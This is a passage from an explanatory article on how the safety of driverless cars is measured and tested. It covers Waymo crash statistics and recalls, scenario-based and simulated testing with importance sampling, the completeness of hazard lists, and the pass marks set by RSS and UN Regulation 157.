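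Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it gives no separate figure for them. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice the national rate of deaths per mile, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

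Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, but none only 0.25% of the time. Whether the record shows that Waymo's fleet is less deadly than human drivers therefore depends on how many of those three crashes were fatal. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024, when the fleet had covered about 50 million miles and human drivers would have had about one.

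### Other operators

No similar calculation is possible for the other American fleets, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo reports its miles voluntarily. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but without mileage these counts don't show either fleet's crash rate.

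Jang avoided the problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of the total than they do among human drivers. These shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes, so a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still have far too many.

Tesla's driverless fleet has driven too few miles to show how safe it is. It had covered about 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to a report by the news site Electrek cited in 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Human drivers crashing at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none about a quarter of the time.

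### The school-bus recall

Waymo combines all 271.3 million of its miles into one total, although the software changed many times over those miles. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different makers' emergency-braking systems. It also points out that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. But an average over all versions can hide a bad one, such as the version in use in late 2025.

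American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again while the bus was still loading or unloading. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces this to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An older feature makes the car move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as holding up the school bus and moved it on.

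The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that such cases had become more frequent and found the cause. A corrected version reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's problems with passing school buses involved no collisions, so they don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint that the company's software updates were "clearly not working as intended". A year later, in November 2026, federal regulators had a query open into whether the fix had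 worked.

### Freeways and the California ban

Waymo's safety record covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. When it began carrying passengers on freeways, it extended its operational design domain to roads that its 95% figure does not cover.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six Waymo cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well its cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, slow down in them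 and give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Waymo cars were again involved in closed-lane incidents in autumn. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company's recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in which cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. A Waymo car then tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

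California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the earlier corrections. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt at the Highway 101 site, and stopped using freeways everywhere. This change affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

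Two recalls followed within days, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and it had no remedy as of the end of November.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June fix made a difference, because a comparison needs the number of freeway miles driven before and after it or, better still, the number of closures the cars passed. The incidents were also clustered. On one day in May, seven cars running the same software encountered the same cones, which is closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

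### Could anyone have found these failures sooner?

In every one of these cases, operation is how the failure actually came to light. That doesn't mean it was the only way.

The school-bus failure looks like the easiest to catch beforehand. The law is a written rule, and the software had one goal of waiting for the bus and another of not obstructing it. An engineer comparing the two goals could have seen that they might conflict, but not how often, because the older feature had caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Running the new release through simulated or recorded school-bus stops might well have shown how often. The filing does not describe Waymo's tests before the release, so it is unclear whether the company left such stops out or included them and saw nothing wrong.

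Any engineer listing freeway hazards would also include construction zones, and road agencies plan many closures in advance. The filing again describes software that ranked two reasonable goals in the wrong order, this time putting avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the roadworks. It doesn't specify whether a written rule or a learned component did the ranking. A reviewer could have found the mistake in a written rule by analysis, but testing was probably the only way to find it in a learned component. The second cause given in the filing is that the software failed to recognise the zone at all, which depends on how real signs and cones look to the sensors.

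The recurrence in October is harder to explain because Waymo by then had more than a dozen real examples to build tests from. Either the tests were too similar to those examples or the later incidents had a different cause, but the published accounts do not show which.

Floods better show the value of operating on public roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Engineers know that cars should not drive into deep water, and they can calculate how deep is too deep. But judging depth from the water's surface is a perception problem, and a simulator helps only if it reproduces the look of real floodwater. Waymo first narrowed the ODD. NHTSA describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles while Waymo worked on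 a permanent one. Waymo could keep its cars away from floods and off freeways without learning more about how the software detects water or cones.

### When older miles still count

A fleet of Waymo's size can follow the strict rule of restarting the count after every software change and still get some results quickly. Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rates. If a new software version has three, one week is enough to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about three and a half weeks without one. For fatal crashes, it would take about eight months without one, and the software will have changed again by then.

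Beating human drivers is also a lenient test for an update. It is more useful to compare the update with the previous version, which had about 2.7 injury crashes a week. A version with twice as many would still be far safer than human drivers, and detecting the increase would take about a month of driving. The bad school-bus release, which was on most of the fleet for about two months, would never have been detected from crash counts.

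A list of the parts that changed is not enough to decide whether miles driven with an older version count as evidence for a new one. In the school-bus case, the faulty behaviour came from a long-used feature that had caused no harm before the information it received changed.

The evidence is more encouraging for a move to a new city. Across Waymo's five cities, the fleet's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's rate is therefore a better guide to a new city than its percentage reduction relative to human drivers, which varies with the crash rate of local drivers. A forecast of 0.5 to 0.9 per million miles would be reasonable for a similar sixth city.

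If a new city has the same conditions in different proportions, reweighting the crash rate for each condition can adjust the forecast. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles by day and 1.0 by night. With 30% of its miles at night, its overall rate is 0.65. In a city where half its miles are at night, the forecast would be 0.75. The method needs a measured rate for every condition. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so reweighting their miles can't produce a rate for snow.

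Actuaries have a standard way of handing over from old evidence to new, called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to driverless cars whose ODD changes. The estimate for a new place is

Z × (rate observed there) + (1 − Z) × (rate from the older record)

where Z starts at zero and approaches one as local miles build up. How fast it should rise depends on how much places have differed in the past. If they have differed little, the older record deserves its weight for a long time. Five cities give some idea of this for surface streets in warm places. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in future locations or for other companies, whose software has no shared history with Waymo's at all.

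Waymo had driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, and may well have learned something from them about how its cars follow, merge and brake. But that record could not show how often a car at freeway speed would drive through a row of cones, which was the main hazard on freeways.

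## Testing in chosen scenarios and in simulation

Scenario-based testing replaces miles of ordinary driving with chosen situations. For example, a tester can set up a row of cones on a closed track or in a simulator and send the car at them a thousand times at freeway speed. This is much quicker because very little happens in most ordinary miles. But the results don't show how dangerous the car is overall until someone works out how often it will meet cones and which other hazards to test.

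### From recorded traffic to a list of tests

One influential method comes from PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019. The federal economics ministry funded the project, and its partners included Opel and Audi, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *PEGASUS*. *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project turns recordings of traffic into tests.

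The partners first convert their data, from sources such as road trials, accident databases and driving simulators, into one format. Software then adds quantities that the sensors did not record, such as the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed. For each moment, it estimates the probability that a known scenario is happening, such as another car cutting in. It extracts the data for each scenario and groups it by type, so each new cut-in adds to the statistics on how fast and how close cut-ins are. Testers then choose combinations of these values to run. The recordings give other cars' positions relative to the recording car, so the software must also convert these into fixed paths over the ground. Otherwise the other cars would move with the car under test, and braking earlier would not change the distance between them.

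*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario is described in words ("another car cuts in"). A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range or a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value and is the only kind that can be run.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) describes each cut-in by the two cars' speeds, the initial gap between them, and the highest sideways speed of the car cutting in. In Japanese highway data, the difference in speed is correlated with the gap, so analysts have to estimate how often each pair of values occurs. The sideways speed is nearly independent of the other values, so they can estimate its frequency separately and multiply the two. Any combination more frequent than a chosen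 threshold counts as "reasonably foreseeable", and the car must be tested against it. The threshold is a judgement about what society will accept. The carmakers use a model of a careful human driver to decide what the car must achieve in each cut-in.

Japan also proposed the international standard for this kind of testing, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), which covers only limited-access highways. Under the standard, the developer sets a safety objective, defines the range of relevant scenarios, selects those with factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and assigns each resulting test to a suitable platform. PEGASUS assigns tests by cost. It runs every scenario in traffic simulation first, then moves those that depend on a human driver's reactions to a driving simulator and those that depend on the car's handling to a track with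 robot-driven traffic. The car goes onto public roads once almost all scenarios have been resolved, and its recordings from those drives go back into the database.

ISO 34502 derives its scenarios from the road and deliberately leaves out weaknesses of a particular system, such as a classifier that mislabels objects. This lets a regulator use the same scenarios for every manufacturer. But a list made this way for city streets could include a pedestrian crossing in the dark without showing that Uber's software would repeatedly reclassify her. Finding that flaw requires running the real perception software, or analysing the system itself, which ISO 34502 leaves to other standards.

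### Weighting results by exposure

The simplest way to turn scenario results into a crash rate is to multiply two numbers:

failures per mile = (cut-ins per mile) × (chance of failure in a cut-in)

The first estimate can come from recorded traffic and the second from a simulator or track. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that ISO 21448 includes a decomposition of this kind, and that the error probability of the product is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two estimates. Multiplying two upper limits at 97.5% confidence therefore gives a combined limit at 95%.

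Suppose traffic data show that a car meets a sharp cut-in at most once in 1,000 miles. To show that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 cut-ins, again at 97.5% confidence, a tester needs about 37,000 representative runs without a failure. Together, these two limits imply at most one cut-in failure in 10 million miles. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million miles without such a failure.

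The first number is the weak one, because how often a car meets a cut-in depends partly on how it drives. Other drivers cut in more often ahead of a car that leaves long gaps, so traffic data recorded from human-driven cars may not apply to it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots. Such a car may react well to each cut-in but cause more of them than it should, and a test that begins with the cut-in can't detect that.

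### Making crashes more frequent

Researchers can capture this interaction by letting simulated traffic develop around the car, but then crashes become rare again. They address this with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating small probabilities.

Let x stand for everything the other road users do in one run, and p(x) for how probable that is in real traffic. The tester draws runs from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the exaggeration:

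P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. If a sequence of manoeuvres is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash that follows it counts as one thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a car crashes in one realistic run in a million. Estimating this to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as it did for road deaths, and therefore about 96 million plain runs. Now suppose that q makes the car crash in 10% of runs and that all the crashes have equal weight. Each then counts as one hundred-thousandth of a crash, and the number of runs needed is

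n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − 0.1)/0.1 ≈ 864

This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but its estimate is accurate only if q includes every kind of crash. Suppose 60% of the real risk comes from cut-ins and 40% from loads falling off trucks. If no load falls in the test, the estimate settles at 0.6 crashes per million runs instead of 1. Further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number, and the results give no sign of the mistake.

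Mathematically, q(x) must be above zero wherever a crash could really happen, but if it is barely above zero there, the estimate can still be unreliable. If falling loads cause a crash in only one test run in 10 million, each such crash has a weight of 4, and the estimate is correct on average. But the chance of seeing one in 864 runs is below one in 10,000. Almost every tester would report a rate of about 0.6 per million, and a very unlucky one would report more than 4,000 per million. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the usual remedy of building q as a mixture that covers each separate cluster of dangerous scenarios, which requires the tester to know about the clusters first.

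### The Michigan experiments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues fitted a traffic model to large sets of recorded driving from Michigan. Ten times a second, each simulated car either changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration, with probabilities taken from the recordings. To test an automated car, a neural network raises the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle at that moment makes a dangerous move, while all the others drive normally. The method changes only a few decisions because each run's weight is the product of the ratios of original to altered probabilities at every step, and changing many decisions would make the weights vary wildly.

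Training this network is difficult because nearly every moment of driving is harmless and contributes nothing to its training. Feng and colleagues deleted these moments from the training data, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one task. They proved that this makes the training signal less noisy without changing its average.

The table shows how many runs they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

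| Test | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

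On the 400-metre highway, the network made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only 2,100. With equal weights, about 9,300 runs would have been enough. Unequal weights added about 80,000 more, which gives an idea of how far practice falls short of the 864-run example.

Feng and colleagues also checked the weighted results against 234 million plain runs, and the rates of different crash types and severities agreed within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works. However, at the overall crash rate they report, the plain runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, so the check confirms that rate only to within about a third.

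The track tests used a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban course, with simulated surrounding traffic. The team estimated that their full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they used a simpler one. The track speed-up of more than 100,000 times therefore applies to simplified traffic, and the speed-up of about 2,000 times found in simulation is a better guide to what the method can do.

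The real car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The experiment therefore tested planning and control, while most of the difficulty with learned components is in perception. Feng and colleagues say they varied two of the six layers that PEGASUS uses to describe a scenario, the road's shape and the moving objects. Roadworks belong to the third layer, temporary changes to the road, and floods to the fifth, environmental conditions. Waymo's recent failures with both could not have appeared in this test, and weighting the results cannot account for a hazard that is missing from both p and q.

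They also found that when the network chose its own training runs, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A network can't learn that a dangerous move causes crashes if it never makes that move in training, and it can score well by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

Newer work builds the method into larger test programmes. *TeraSim* (2025) uses it in a traffic simulator designed to uncover unknown hazards. Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Feng's, propose that an independent body should give automated cars two tests. One resembles a human driving test, with set scenarios such as cut-ins and following another vehicle, at several levels of risk. The other estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. They want both because ordinary situations matter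 too, and they cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their paper describes the proposed tests and leaves the results for an open-source driving system to a second part.

### Searching for failures

Developers often want to find failures to fix and don't need to know how frequent they are. They can then drop the weights and simply search for failures. Feng and colleagues did this in a preliminary exercise, where a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received 20 points for every crash it caused. In one crash, three vehicles boxed in the car under test. In another, one vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lanes into the gap this had created.

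Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, because a developer might reasonably ignore an improbable crash, such as one in which three drivers box in a car by accident. The method trains an agent to cause crashes but deducts points at each step for improbable events, in proportion to the logarithm of their probability. Because logarithms add where probabilities multiply, the total penalty reflects how unlikely the whole sequence is. A crash that needs three drivers each to make a one-in-1,000 move has a probability of one in a billion and a penalty of 20.7. A crash that needs a single one-in-10,000 move has a penalty of 9.2, so training favors it.

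Neither kind of search produces a crash rate. The share of runs that fail depends on how good the search is, and the probability of the most likely failure leaves out all the others. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that mixes virtual and physical vehicles, makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive whenever the car under test copes well. This raised the frequency of hazardous events, defined as a time to collision under 2.5 seconds, from 2.64% to 5.80%. The higher figure depends on the traffic's behavior as much as the car's. An unsuccessful search also does not show that a car is safe, since a better search might have found a failure.

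The two approaches work well together, though. A search can find a cluster of dangerous scenarios that the tester had not thought of, and the tester can then add that cluster to q.

### How a simulator earns trust

All the simulated results depend on the assumption that the real car would crash when the simulated one does. Engineers call the difference between how the two behave the simulation gap. Some mathematical proofs about vehicles rely on an assumed limit on this gap, and approval rules require evidence about it. In both cases, somebody has to compare the simulator with real drives.

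A simulator's driver models have to suit the purpose of the study. SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues adapted, comes with simple driver models that never crash. That doesn't matter in a study of congestion, but it would make every car under test look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues replaced these models with ones fitted to recorded driving. An earlier version of Liu and colleagues' study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that its simulated traffic produces realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types.

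Simulated sensors need a separate comparison with real ones. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association starts from the physics of each sensor and works out what could disturb it. The strength of a radar echo, for instance, depends on the reflecting object's size, shape and material, and falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves one sixteenth of the signal. A truck reflects so strongly that its echo can hide a motorcycle beside it. A simulator that draws both vehicles accurately but treats their echoes separately would not reproduce this effect. Testers can check for this error by parking a real motorcycle beside a real truck at measured distances and comparing where the real and simulated radars fail to detect it.

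Physics can therefore identify what to compare, but the number of comparisons limits how much they prove. Suppose a team repeats 100 simulated cut-ins on a track and the outcomes agree every time. By the rule of three, the simulator and the track could still disagree in up to 3% of cut-ins. If cut-ins like these happen in one run in 10,000, the simulator could be missing up to three crashes per million runs, which is three times the crash rate in the earlier example. Importance sampling can reduce the statistical error of a simulated crash rate almost to zero, but it does not reduce this error.

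*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* compares ten ways of reducing road testing, including scenario-based testing and a fully virtual road test, and finds that none can fully replace real driving. It rates the virtual road test as mathematically clear but not ready for use.

A newer kind of simulator is itself a neural network, called a "world model", which developers train on recorded drives to predict what the car's sensors will record next, given what the car does. It can generate drives that never took place, such as one down a familiar street in snow. Developers don't have to specify by hand how wet asphalt reflects headlights, so testers can run the car's real perception software on varied, realistic images, whereas the Michigan track tests bypassed that software.

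But a world model learns from recordings, and recordings contain few of the events that testers most want to simulate. A model trained on many puddles and few floods might show a car driving through deep water and out the other side. The images would look convincing, which would make the error harder to notice. If the developer also trained the driving software on the same recordings, the simulator and the software could be wrong about the same events, and the car would then pass the test. A world model also does not automatically provide a reliable p(x), because it may generate an event at a different rate from the real one. Testers therefore have to check a learned simulator against real drives left out of both networks' training data, particularly in the conditions they intend to simulate.

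### What is missing from the list

Pütz and colleagues accept that approving a car this way "strongly depends on the verification of completeness", but argue that building that verification into the method is more sensible than relying on mileage alone. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association objects that a database like theirs contains only what somebody has recorded. Its own approach divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and lists what can physically disturb each. ISO 34502 includes this method, and Japan's economy ministry, METI, says in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that the method derives scenarios "without omission".

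This has some merit. Another vehicle can go straight, change lane or turn, and it can come from ahead, behind or the side, so the combinations form a finite grid. The carmakers tested their grid on 633,639 Japanese accident records from 2018 and 2019. In many of these accidents, an automated car could take the place of either vehicle, so the records gave about a million scenes of accidents between vehicles. The grid covered 99.89% of them.

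The remaining 0.11% are scenes in which the records list the other vehicle's manoeuvre only as "other". The percentage therefore measures how often the records name a manoeuvre, and with a grid this coarse it could hardly have been much lower. Nearly half of all the scenes are in a single cell, where both vehicles were going straight in the same direction away from an intersection. That cell could hold both a bump in a sunny traffic jam and a high-speed crash in fog. The records also show human drivers' mistakes, and an automated car may make different ones.

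Finer descriptions also have gaps. The carmakers' definition of a cut-in requires the other car's sideways speed to rise steadily and then return to zero. A driver who starts to move over, hesitates and then continues may not fit this definition and would then be missing from the statistics, even though the hesitation might confuse a planner. *scenario.center* (2024) finds that existing databases either lack urban scenarios or can't combine all scenarios of one type in a single set of parameters.

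No analysis can show that a list of hazards is complete, because whoever writes it can't check it against hazards they haven't thought of. But field data can be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events.

After a billion miles, Koopman's imaginary car with 100 hazards has met almost none of them exactly once, so the estimated chance that its next surprise will be new is close to zero. For his car with 100,000 hazards, about 990 of its 1,000 surprises are of types seen only once, so the estimate is 99%. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 difficult events, including 40 of types seen only once, the chance that its next difficult event will be of a new type is 0.4%. If such events happen every 1,000 miles, the fleet will meet a new type about every 250,000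 miles.

The estimate depends on how finely the events are divided into categories. No cell in the Japanese grid contains exactly one accident, so the estimate would be zero. Sorting the same accidents further by weather, lighting and road surface would leave many cells with a single accident, which would raise the estimate. The categories have to be chosen by analysing what affects the car, then filled with events from driving. The estimate also holds only for the conditions in which the fleet has driven.

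## Pass marks calculated from physics and models of human drivers

Testers need a pass mark for each scenario, even if their list of scenarios is complete. Some cut-ins leave so little room that no driver could avoid a crash, so testers have to decide which collisions count as the automated car's failure. Engineers have tried to calculate the pass mark from either the physics of braking or a model of how a good human driver would react.

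### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to showing safety by counting miles driven. They assumed the public would accept driverless cars only if the cars caused deaths a thousand times less often than human drivers, or about once in a billion hours. Showing this by driving would take roughly 30 billion miles.

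RSS starts from the "duty of care" in tort law, which is the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, among them that a driver should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

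- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car guarantees once it has responded.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The formula covers the worst case these constants allow, in which the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap required. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is narrowest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing where they stop is enough.

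The proof is by induction. A car sets off at a safe distance. If the gap ever falls below d, the car has to brake by at least b_min, after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it can't hit the front car while doing this. Afterwards the car is either at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies to the next stretch of driving.

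A car that follows the rule will therefore never hit the car ahead, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. If all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents, a result they call "utopia". For a single compliant car among ordinary drivers, they claim only that it will not cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

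### What the constants do to the result

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The table changes one constant at a time. It also gives the number of cars a lane could carry each hour if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the calculated distance.

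| Constants | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 m | 1,600 |
| b_min of 6 instead of 4 | 22 m | 2,700 |
| b_max of 10 instead of 8 | 45 m | 1,400 |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 57 m | 1,200 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m | 1,000 |

Changing b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the distance. The right value depends on the car's brakes, tyres and load, and on the road surface, so no theorem can determine it. The proof is valid for either value, but it applies only to a car that can brake at least that hard. If a car keeps 22 metres because its developers assumed braking of 6 m/s², but worn tyres allow only 4, it will still be doing about 12 m/s (27 mph) when it hits a front car that brakes at 8 m/s².

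The response time also has to be measured, because each extra tenth of a second adds about three metres. This matters for designs that move some of the computing out of the car, which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) covers.

The value of b_max is partly a choice, because the front car's braking ability is unknown to the rear car. A high value is a safer assumption but makes the driving more cautious. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the constants as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads.

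IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users (IEEE, 2022), but leaves the values to developers. A developer whose model uses a following distance, for example, has to assume some limit on how hard the front car brakes. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road, who could physically jump in front of a car at any moment. Drivers don't plan for that. A car that had to be able to stop within five metres, with a half-second response and braking of 6 m/s², could go no faster than about 12 mph.

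A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives developers ways to choose values for a given scenario, update them as it unfolds and check them against the safety model's output (IEEE, 2024). The working group has also published a review of research on how road users move, and IEEE (2026) reports a May 2026 amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. Research on road users can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and government agencies attend only occasionally, as observers.

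### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 (2021) sets numerical pass marks for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) calls it the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey.

At 60 km/h, the text published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires a car to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. With the other constants from the earlier example, RSS would require 30 metres if b_min is 4 m/s² and 17 metres if it is 6 m/s². The two distances are equal if the car can guarantee braking of about 4.4 m/s².

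For cut-ins, the regulation specifies which collisions a car must avoid. The test applies at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. If v is the difference in speed, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first term comes from physics. A car closing at speed v and braking at 6 m/s² needs a gap of v²/(2 × 6) to match the other vehicle's speed, and dividing this by v gives a time to collision. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. If a car is doing 30 m/s and another cuts in at 20 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the formula assumed braking of 4 m/s², the gap would be 16 metres, and the car would be allowed to crash in many more cut-ins.

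The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches that point and the other vehicle keeps its speed. It therefore does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

The formula's constants came from negotiation. GlobalAutoRegs' list of working papers, *UN Regulation No. 157*, shows that the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers commented on proposed deceleration thresholds on 21 January 2020, and that Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test two days later. The list also includes industry papers from July 2021 on "feasible decelerations" and on concerns about the regulation's driver model.

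Even with the formula fixed, testers have choices to make. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which takes cut-ins and similar scenarios from recordings of German motorway traffic, explains that the regulation describes its tests only in general terms, so the technical service, which carries out the approval tests, picks the exact speeds and distances. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the way testers turn scenarios into parameters also affects the assessment, and that the size of the effect depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criterion.

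### Two models of a careful driver

Where the regulation's specific rules don't apply, a system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation provides two computer models of such a driver as guidance. Testers can run a model through a scenario, and if the modelled driver avoids a crash, the automated car should too.

One model, from Japan's carmakers, treats sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane as normal wandering. Once another vehicle goes beyond that, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, it shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver brakes and by about 9.5 metres during braking. So the driver avoids the crash only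 if the gap is at least 21 metres when the other vehicle crosses the 0.375-metre limit.

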